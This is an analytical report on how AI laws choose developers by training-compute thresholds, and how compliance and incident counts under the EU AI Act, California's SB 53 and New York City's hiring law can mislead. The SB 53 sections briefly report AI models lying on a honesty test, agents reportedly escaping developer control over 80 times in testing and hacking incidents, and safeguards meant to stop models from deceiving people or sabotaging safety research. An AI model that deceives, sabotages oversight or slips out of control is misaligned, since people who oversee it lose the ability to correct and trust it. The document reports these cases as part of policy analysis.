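The laws require only some developers to publish test results and report incidents, and they select those developers mainly by training compute. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. But compute is an input, and it is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. The number of models above a legal threshold therefore depends on accounting rules, the price of chips and what developers choose to reveal.

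### The thresholds in force

The European Union has two compute thresholds. A model counts as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, so its developer must also evaluate it and report serious incidents.

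Neither threshold is absolute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. Developers can also argue that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

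California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers above it count as "large" and have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework, if they and their affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Late amendments to SB 53 raised this figure from $100 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Because affiliates count, a small laboratory could become a large developer when a bigger company buys it, even if its models stay the same. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 doesn't become a large developer until 2028.

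The US government had its own reporting rule for less than 15 months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. xAI's Grok-3, released a month later, was the first model above 10^26 operations in the database of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. A count of released models above that threshold would have been zero while the order was in force. Companies may still have filed reports, because the order also covered models they were planning.

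Legislators and officials can change these thresholds, and each change would mean that figures from before and after it are not directly comparable. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models. It raised this to 10^23 because its examples of smaller models came from academics and non-profits, which it didn't think the law should cover.

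The 10^25 threshold may change next. Article 51, as published on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

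### What counts as training compute

For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens, which are the short pieces of text a model learns from. A small model can therefore need more compute than a large one if it is trained on enough tokens. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the general-purpose threshold, while a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below it.

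Developers also do a lot of computing around the main training run, and the guidelines specify which of it counts towards 10^25.

| Use of compute | Counts towards the EU's 10^25 line? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model | Yes |
| Training an existing model whose weights the developer builds into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private, including discarded samples | Yes |
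| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a "parent" model from which the developer distils this one | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during training | No |
| Failed experiments and research that only taught the staff something | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |

The last exclusion is sensible, since otherwise a developer could push its model over the threshold by testing it more. The rules on synthetic data are more awkward. In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Two trillion of those tokens are synthetic, selected as the best tenth of the 20 trillion generated by an earlier model of the same size. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, so generating all 20 trillion tokens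 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning adds 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the law presumes systemic risk. If the developer puts the synthetic text online, the guidelines appear to let it leave out the compute used to generate that text, and the total for the same model falls to 6.5 × 10^24.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, creates a bigger gap. A developer could train a large model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then distil it into a small one with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The small model may inherit much of the large one's ability, but under the guidelines it falls well below 10^25 FLOP.

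An honest estimation error can also put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. The guidelines accept an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. If a developer estimates 9.5 × 10^24, the true figure could be above 1.2 × 10^25.

SB 53 is much less detailed. It counts the compute used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but doesn't mention synthetic data. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate private training data, it could reasonably argue that its model is below California's threshold. A more cautious developer with an identical model might count both and comply with the law's requirements.

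The regimes also differ when one company modifies another's model. In the EU, the second company normally becomes responsible for the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a company that uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for further training creates a second systemic-risk model under EU rules. If the original developer did the same training, there would still be only one, because the EU treats everything a developer does after the main training run as part of the same model.

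The second company would probably have no duties in California. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of compute, and this company has used less.

Secrecy can bring more companies under the EU's rules. If a company doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original systemic-risk model and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In the example, that is 20 times lower than the limit would be if the original developer had published its figure.

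### Why the number of models above a line is a poor trend

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to a summary of findings by Epoch AI. At that rate, a compute threshold set at the size of the largest training run would be only a tenth of the size of the largest run about 17 months later.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its more cautious scenario gave about 10 models and its more aggressive one about 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028. These counts are cumulative, so they would not fall even if every developer stopped training.

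Much of this growth will come from models that are no longer close to the frontier. Epoch expected only about 11 notable models in 2030 to use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. This relative count is a better measure of how many developers are keeping up with the leaders, but it doesn't measure whether the leaders' models are getting more dangerous.

As chips get cheaper, more models cross a fixed compute threshold. If the price of compute halves, a company that could afford 6 × 10^24 FLOP can now afford 1.2 × 10^25, and it enters the EU's count without spending more. Better training methods have the opposite effect. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that would once have taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes 7.5 × 10^24 two years later, so it drops out of the count even though it is just as capable.

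Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks despite using less training compute. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for the later stages. New techniques for training "reasoning" models then made the later stages much more productive. In Epoch's rough illustration, a developer could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, as long as it spent $2 million on the new techniques.

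Reasoning models also do more computation when people use them, because they work through a problem before answering. Customers who pay for more of this computation can get better answers from the same model, but it is not training compute. Epoch's summary reports that the cost of running models at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, so improving answers this way is getting cheaper.

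The EU's official count of models with systemic risk could fall while the number of models above the 10^25 compute threshold rises. The law presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk because it presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones, and the Commission says that this standard will rise over time. A developer may be able to show that its 2027 model falls short of the standard, even if a similar model would have met it in 2024. If the Commission accepts many such arguments, it will classify fewer models as posing systemic risk.

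Lawmakers still need some way to decide who is covered. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommend that governments be able to replace the measure as well as the cutoff. That is good advice for regulation, but each replacement would make it harder to compare counts of covered models over time.

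### Epoch AI's counts and their errors

In its most detailed public list, which runs to mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models that it thought had used at least 10^25 FLOP. It also named 22 that were probably below that threshold but might be above it. Ten of the 33 were speculative, so the count is 23 without them and 55 if all the uncertain models are included. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

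The choice of threshold makes an even bigger difference. Epoch gives a numerical estimate for 25 of the 33 models, and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26. If the EU had adopted the American threshold, its count would have been far lower for the same models.

Epoch bases its best estimates of training compute on a model's size and training data, or on the chips and time its developer used. When developers don't disclose these, Epoch often estimates compute from benchmark scores instead. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

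A single assumption can have the same effect. Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. But the model outperformed Inflection-2, which used 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch assumed that it used at least that much and put it on the list.

Counts also depend on what is treated as one model. Epoch counts models that share a main training run as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a single entry. The EU does much the same when one developer makes all the versions. But California requires a new transparency report for each substantially modified version, so one entry on Epoch's list could correspond to several reports.

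### Whether developers disclose less

Public evidence suggests that leading developers reveal little about training compute and may be revealing less than before. Of the 33 models, only Inflection-2 has a compute figure listed by Epoch that came directly from the developer's announcement. The Foundation Model Transparency Index also fell in 2025, with compute among the major gaps.

All ten of Epoch's speculative entries are models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that appeared in 2024 or 2025. This is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it seems, because OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's compute in 2023 either. The compute of some newer models is also harder to estimate because Epoch doesn't trust its benchmark method for reasoning models.

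Epoch's summary of findings lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The same page links to polling data from July 2026. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, there should have been a larger run by then. Developers may not have disclosed larger runs, growth may have slowed, or Epoch may not have updated the sentence.

The longer-term trend is more encouraging. Since 2010, the number of notable models with known training compute has grown by 18% a year, compared with 12% for all notable models. In 2023, training compute was known for 44 of 70 notable models. But these figures include Epoch's own estimates, so they partly reflect Epoch's work rather than developers' disclosures.

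The laws do little to make training compute figures public. SB 53 doesn't require developers to include them in transparency reports. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission, but not the public, within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and must give its compute estimate to two significant figures. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must also record the computing resources they used and give that documentation to the AI Office on request. Regulators' data on compute could therefore improve while outsiders' estimates get worse.

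Regulators' figures will also need careful interpretation. A developer may have to notify the Commission before training starts, so some notifications could concern models that it later cancels. Developers also have until August 2, 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, and many filings shortly before that deadline could be mistaken for a surge in large models.

Thresholds may have caused some of the secrecy about training compute, but competition is enough to explain most of it, since compute figures reveal a lot about a company's costs and strategy. Thresholds probably have the strongest effect on developers close to them. A developer that publishes a figure of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP can no longer argue that its model falls below a threshold of 10^25.

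### Bunching

Developers could also change the training run itself. Fines for breaking the EU's rules can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and compliance takes staff and time. A company planning to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP might therefore decide to use slightly less compute and stay below the 10^25 threshold. If several companies did so, their models would bunch just below it.

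To measure bunching, an analyst chooses a narrow range just below the line and estimates how many cases would be there without the rule. The usual method is to fit a smooth curve to cases farther from the line, where nobody has much reason to adjust. The excess is then

**bunching = observed count − expected count**

If there are 90 cases in the range and the curve predicts 60, the excess is 30. A similar shortage just above the threshold makes the finding more convincing, because it suggests where the extra cases came from.

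French companies are a well-documented example. A firm with 50 employees has had to set up a works council, share profits with its staff and take on other duties that smaller firms avoid. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. These duties are the obvious explanation, since nothing about running a business makes 49 a natural size.

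Some of those firms may have adjusted their reported headcount instead of their hiring. Research at INSEE, the French statistics office, found that the jump was much smaller in payroll records than in tax data, where firms stated the number themselves. AI developers could do something similar with compute, since a developer can reduce its reported compute by publishing its synthetic data, without changing the model.

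Nvidia openly adapted a product to a regulatory threshold. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia's A100 could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second, the limit under the rule. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. A count of restricted chip exports would have fallen steeply while China continued to buy very similar chips.

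The government closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection-speed test and adding a limit on processing power relative to chip size. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had much less processing power but fast memory, so it was well suited to running trained models. Analysts could see both responses in Nvidia's published specifications without needing a statistical test.

AI training runs are much harder to study than French firms or Nvidia's chips, because there are few of them and developers rarely publish their compute. If 40 models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP of training compute, about two would fall between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25. If four developers that had planned to go slightly over the 10^25 threshold stopped at 9 × 10^24 instead, that range would contain six. With exact compute figures, this would be fairly strong evidence that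 developers were avoiding the threshold, because chance alone would produce six or more less than 2% of the time.

The evidence almost disappears when the compute figures are estimates. If about two thirds of estimates are within a factor of two of the truth, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could easily be listed at 5 × 10^24 or 1.7 × 10^25. It has only about a one in eight chance of being listed in the right range, so the four extra models add only about half a model to the expected count of two. Even without them, chance would produce a count of three or more about a third of the time, so such a small increase would not stand out.

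Widening the range to start at 5 × 10^24 doesn't help much. It includes one or two of the four extra models, but it also raises the expected count without bunching to six, and a count that size normally varies by two or three in either direction. Epoch's real estimates are often less precise than this. Even its most confident grade allows for a threefold error either way.

Epoch's list can't show whether developers are keeping models below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because it includes only models thought to be above it. Six of the 25 models with numerical estimates are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, whereas developers avoiding the threshold would cluster just below it. But one of the six, Inflection-2.5, is in that range because of an assumption, and developers released nearly all the models on the list before the EU's duties began in August 2025.

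A smaller training run doesn't prove that a developer is avoiding a threshold. Epoch attributes GPT-5's lower training compute to better training methods and pressure to release quickly, and doesn't mention regulation. The most advanced developers probably have little reason to stay below 10^25 FLOP, since they would fall far behind their rivals. Companies just behind the frontier have more to gain from staying under a threshold, as do companies that modify other developers' models and can keep their own compute just under a third of what the original model used.

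The AI Office could look for bunching with much better data than Epoch has. Notifications mainly concern models above the threshold, but the office can also request technical documentation for most general-purpose models below it, including those between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Many open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement, though their developers often publish enough about model size and training data for anyone to calculate their training compute.

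## What compliance rates count

A compute threshold at least gives a regulator a number to check. Other AI laws apply only to companies that use a system in a certain way. Outsiders usually can't see how a company uses a system, so companies largely decide for themselves whether they are covered. These decisions can distort both parts of a compliance rate: the number of companies that comply and the number required to.

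Suppose 100 companies operate in a city with a new AI law. Forty say the law covers them, and 36 of those comply, so the city publishes a compliance rate of 90%. In fact the law covers 80 companies, and the 40 that wrongly consider themselves exempt do nothing. The true rate is 36 out of 80, or 45%. As long as the companies that deny being covered do nothing,

**true rate = published rate × share of covered companies that say they are covered**

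which here is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

The two rates can move in opposite directions. If the city issues clearer guidance, then in the next year, 60 companies might accept that they are covered, and 48 of them might comply. The published rate would fall from 90% to 80% while the true rate rose from 45% to 60%.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Each year they must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias, and they must publish the results and notify applicants that they use the tool. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

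The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy the same résumé-scoring software and have different duties, though an applicant would see no difference between them. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview 35% needs an audit, but one that reverses those weights doesn't.

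*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an attempt to measure compliance from the outside. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

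The researchers give seven possible reasons why an investigator might find nothing, and several of them are lawful, so the result does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law.

| Why an investigator might find nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use an automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses a tool but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
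| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit done but decided not to publish it | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It sends the notice to applicants by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly not |

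The researchers call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider can count employers that visibly comply but can't tell which of the others should have. When they wrote to the employers to check their results, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using its tools for New York jobs in order to comply, but its website would have looked the same as that of an employer that ignored the law.

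Even the visible results give very different rates. Of 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit, but only 11 (3%) had posted both an audit and a notice. The totals imply that 20 employers had posted at least one of the two, which suggests that they thought the law applied to them. Of those 20, 55% had posted both. None of these figures is the compliance rate, because it is unknown how many employers the law covered.

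The 5% may also be higher than a random sample of the city's employers would have given. Most of the sample were companies that hire Cornell graduates, but the researchers also included employers from a pilot study in which they had already found 14 with audits. They then drew the 391 at random from a list of 511. If all 14 were on that list, about 11 would have been drawn, and they could account for more than half of the 18 audits.

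Some employers may also have complied when they didn't have to. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool fell outside the law. A cautious employer like this is counted as compliant even though the law may not cover it, so visible compliance can overstate the true rate as well as understate it.

### Enforcement by complaint

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints to enforce the law. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives it no power to look for violations itself, and the researchers knew of no complaints when they published. The absence of known complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying, because an applicant can only complain if they know that software helped to reject them, know that the law exists, and suspect that the employer gave the software enough weight to need an audit.

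In the counting identity, the detection rate and the reporting rate are both very low. Suppose 200 employers break the law. Applicants to 20 of these employers find out that software screened them, someone complains about four of the 20, and officials recognise two of those complaints as possible violations. The official count is 1% of the real number. An advertising campaign that told applicants about their rights could easily double the official count, even if employers behaved better that year.

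The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The review, published in December 2025, called the enforcement "ineffective", partly because the department mishandled complaints and made mistakes when checking companies' compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

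AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the city had flagged one compliance problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies. Most of the difference must therefore come from how the inspectors looked and what they counted as a problem.

Seventeen instances could involve fewer than 17 companies. If each was at a different company, 53% of the group had a potential problem. If the companies involved typically lacked both an audit and a notice, only about nine companies, or 28%, had a potential problem. The city found one problem, which implies a rate of 3%. The auditors' findings are also only "potential" violations, since some of the employers might be able to show that the law doesn't cover their tools.

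A newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers had neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. This probably skews the official record towards employers that tried to comply, because officials can see when a posted audit is missing a table, but an employer that posts nothing looks the same to them as one that doesn't use AI.

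The city has since promised more proactive enforcement, which should raise the number of recorded violations steeply even if employers behave no worse.

### What the published audits leave out

The audits that employers publish report an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, and *Null Compliance* found that nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8.

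Local Law 144 doesn't prohibit a low ratio, but publishing one could invite a lawsuit under other discrimination laws. The researchers put the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and point out that a discrimination case can cost much more. The real maximum is uncertain because the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement. An employer with a bad result therefore has a strong reason not to publish it.

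Suppose 100 employers have their tools audited, and 70 get a favourable score, meaning one above 0.8. If 40 of those 70 publish their audits but only two of the other 30 do, 95% of the published audits are favourable, compared with 70% of all audits. If the city later forced every employer to publish, the favourable share of published audits would fall from 95% to 70%, and the tools would appear to have become more biased.

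There are more innocent explanations for the good results. An employer that gets a bad audit may fix its tool or stop using it, which is what the law's supporters hoped for. Vendors also have good commercial reasons to aim for 0.8. But the published audits don't show whether tools improved or bad results went unpublished.

The number of published reports also overstates the number of separate tests. Several of the 18 employers had posted the same report as their software vendor, so there were only 13 different reports. The city lets employers that use the same software pool their data, which helps those with few applicants but can hide a problem at a single employer. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months, and with numbers this small, a few duplicates make a noticeable difference.

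### SB 53 and rules that companies write themselves

California's SB 53 covers so few large developers that an analyst could probably list them, but it lets them write many of the rules they have to follow. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then comply with it. A compliance rate for SB 53 would therefore combine companies that had made very different promises.

The first public dispute arose within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required extra safeguards, meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model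 without them.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also operate independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test of that ability and relied on indirect ones.

OpenAI's system card for the model, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, complicates this defence because it describes the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". An improvement doesn't prove that the model had reached the level OpenAI had in mind, but it makes the lack of a definitive test more important. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, and that seems right even if OpenAI's reading is correct. A company that interprets an unclear rule after seeing its model's results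 can too easily choose an interpretation that it meets.

The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no public ruling has settled the dispute. This release would therefore appear neither on a list of proven violations nor on a list of releases that everyone agreed were compliant. Anyone calculating a compliance rate has to decide whether to count it as compliant, as a breach or not at all. In July, outside experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against deceptive models, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

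The Midas Project made further allegations in September. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law, in which it promised to assign every new model a risk tier in each of four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no such tiers for GPT-5.6 Preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, and pointed to evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework.

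Even if the allegation is correct, the number of violations depends on the unit of counting. OpenAI would have broken one promise for three releases, in four categories each, so a statistician could count one, three or twelve violations. The unit also matters to OpenAI because the law sets its maximum fine per violation.

Companies can also raise their compliance rate by promising less. A developer that breaks four of its 20 commitments has kept 80% of them. If it deletes those four from the next version of its framework and changes nothing else, it keeps 100%. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic did something similar when it wrote a new and much thinner framework for SB 53 and left its more detailed safety policy voluntary. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the thinner framework,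 because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with.

Gallagher relies on the Midas Project's tracking, so this is a critic's account. There is also a reasonable case for flexible rules. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks the law's lack of detail may be a strength because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to specify the best standards. Developers would also promise very little if they had to keep every promise forever. But flexible rules make a rising compliance rate hard to interpret unless someone also records how the rules changed.

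Some developers have also decided that one of their own rules didn't apply, much as employers do in New York. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. Gallagher reports that xAI considered the limit irrelevant to a model designed for coding.

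### Who checks the developers

SB 53 doesn't require outside audits. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required one every year, Mission Local notes. The lack of required audits helps explain why Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan found it unclear in August whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but only because OpenAI let them, and they agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked.

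The state can demand more than a voluntary investigator can. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena about the break-in and other incidents. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that his office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 and accused it of obstructing the investigation, including by withholding details of all the incidents it knew about. According to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, the company responded that it had published technical reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

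The title page of the California Department of Justice's lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. Anyone counting enforcement actions by the statutes on the title page would not list it under SB 53, even though it alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

According to the complaint, OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 rarely requires developers to report a loss of control unless someone is hurt, so a developer could lose control of its agents 80 times, file no reports and still have a perfect compliance rate.

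### Random inspections and registers

A compulsory register would supply the denominator missing from compliance rates. New York City could require every employer above a certain size to declare each year whether it used automated hiring tools and, if it thought the law didn't cover them, why. An employer that now posts nothing would have to make a statement that officials could check. NHTSA used to require a similar statement each month from companies that had no crashes to report.

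But a register's accuracy depends on the declarations in it. New York City relies on its own agencies to declare which AI tools they use, and City & State (2026) quotes a city spokesperson as saying that the latest annual report documented a record number of tools. The agencies may have been using more tools, or they may have declared more of the tools they already used.

Random inspection can test the declarations. In the example of 100 companies, 40 declare that they are covered and 60 that they are not. Suppose inspectors confirm that 36 of the 40 comply, then pick 15 of the other 60 at random and find that the law covers 10 of them, none of which has complied. That suggests about 40 of the 60 are covered, so the total is about 80 and the compliance rate is about 45%. With only 15 inspections, the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 39% to 53%, but even the top of that range is far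 below the published 90%.

Inspections can measure how common violations are only if the companies are chosen at random. Inspectors who follow complaints instead will find more violations per visit, which is a better use of their time if the aim is to punish offenders. A city could make a small share of its inspections random and use the rest to follow leads, as long as it published the two sets of results separately.

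Inspectors would also need access to internal records. An employer's written policy might give a tool's score 30% of the weight, while its busy recruiters interview only the highest-scoring candidates. An inspector would have to compare the scores with the hiring decisions to find that out.

Because there are so few large AI developers, California could inspect all of them and choose at random which releases and commitments to examine in detail. It could also keep a dated copy of every version of each developer's framework. Inspectors could then check each model against the framework in force when it was released, and report separately how many commitments the developer had broken and how many it had dropped.

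## Building a series that means the same thing throughout

Besides their use in checking compliance, dated copies of the rules help an analyst identify which rule each incident was recorded under. The analyst needs to know this to compare incident counts from before and after a legal change, and can then often correct for the break in series. The records should be cleaned before the totals are adjusted, so that duplicates and misdated cases aren't mistaken for an effect of the new rule.

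### Cleaning the records

The analyst first lists the dates on which the definition, coverage, reporting form or deadline changed. The date in the statute may not be enough. Some English police forces adopted a new recording standard before its national start in 2002, and official guidance on AI incidents can change what companies report even if the law stays the same. Changes in coverage are usually the easiest to handle. If a legislature extends a law to smaller developers, the analyst can follow only the companies that the law covered all along.

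The analyst can next try recoding, which means applying the new rule to the old records. This works if the new rule is narrower and the records contain the necessary details, which is only partly true of NHTSA's old crash reports. It doesn't work if the new rule is wider, because companies never reported the extra events. In that case the analyst can instead apply the old rule to the new records. If each rule covers some events that the other leaves out, only the events that meet both are comparable.

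Events that are reportable under every version of a rule can form a separate series. Deaths are the usual choice. California's SB 53 already covers a loss of control that causes a death, and presumably still would if the state also required reports of near misses. But there may be too few deaths to show much, since a rise from two to four could easily be chance. The rule for attributing deaths to AI also has to stay the same, because people agree much less readily on whether an AI system caused a death than on whether someone died.

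The analyst should date each incident by when it happened instead of when a company reported it. If a harm continues for months, as with a biased hiring tool, the analyst can use the date of the first known harm, as long as every record follows the same convention.

Removing duplicates requires deciding what counts as one incident. For their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database and found 12 matching entries for 2025. They estimated that those entries described between 10,014 and 110,025 separate harms. An analyst could reasonably count either entries or harms, but switching between them partway through the series would hide any real trend.

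Finally, the latest figures need an allowance for late reports. If about 11 of every 12 incidents normally reach the regulator by the end of the year in which they happen, and 165 have arrived by then, the expected total is 165 × 12/11 = 180. A new deadline can make this estimate wrong, because reports that used to take a month may now take three days. It is safer to allow the same reporting time for every year, for example by counting only incidents that companies report within six months of happening. That method will miss cases that take longer to find, such as the January 2026 break-in that Anthropic discovered in August.

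In an invented example, a narrower reporting rule replaces an older one on January 1, 2028. The old rule still applies to incidents that happened in 2027, however late companies report them.

| | 2027, old rule | 2028, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received during the year | 250 | 190 |
| Duplicates and updates | −30 | −10 |
| Incidents from earlier years | −35 | −15 |
| Incidents reported after the year ended | +15 | +15 (estimated) |
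| Incidents that happened during the year | 200 | 180 |

Reports fell by 24%, but incidents fell by only 10%. The analyst still has to deal with the change in definition.

### Estimating a bridging factor

A bridging factor comes from a period in which somebody has applied both rules to the same events:

**bridging factor = count under the new rule ÷ count under the old rule**

Suppose the regulator's staff judged every 2027 incident under both rules. All 200 met the old rule and 150 of them also met the new one, so the factor is 150 ÷ 200 = 0.75. The 180 incidents counted under the new rule in 2028 are then equivalent to 180 ÷ 0.75 = 240 under the old rule. Incidents therefore rose by 20%, although the unadjusted count fell by 10%.

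The analyst could have reached the same answer by comparing the 150 incidents that met the new rule in 2027 with the 180 in 2028. The factor is most useful for earlier years, when nobody applied both rules. If 160 incidents met the old rule in 2026, about 120 of them would probably have met the new one.

The factor is estimated from only 200 incidents, so its standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200), or about 0.03. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 0.81, which puts the old-rule equivalent for 2028 between roughly 220 and 260. The number of incidents also varies by chance from year to year, and allowing for this in the 2028 count widens the range to about 200 to 280.

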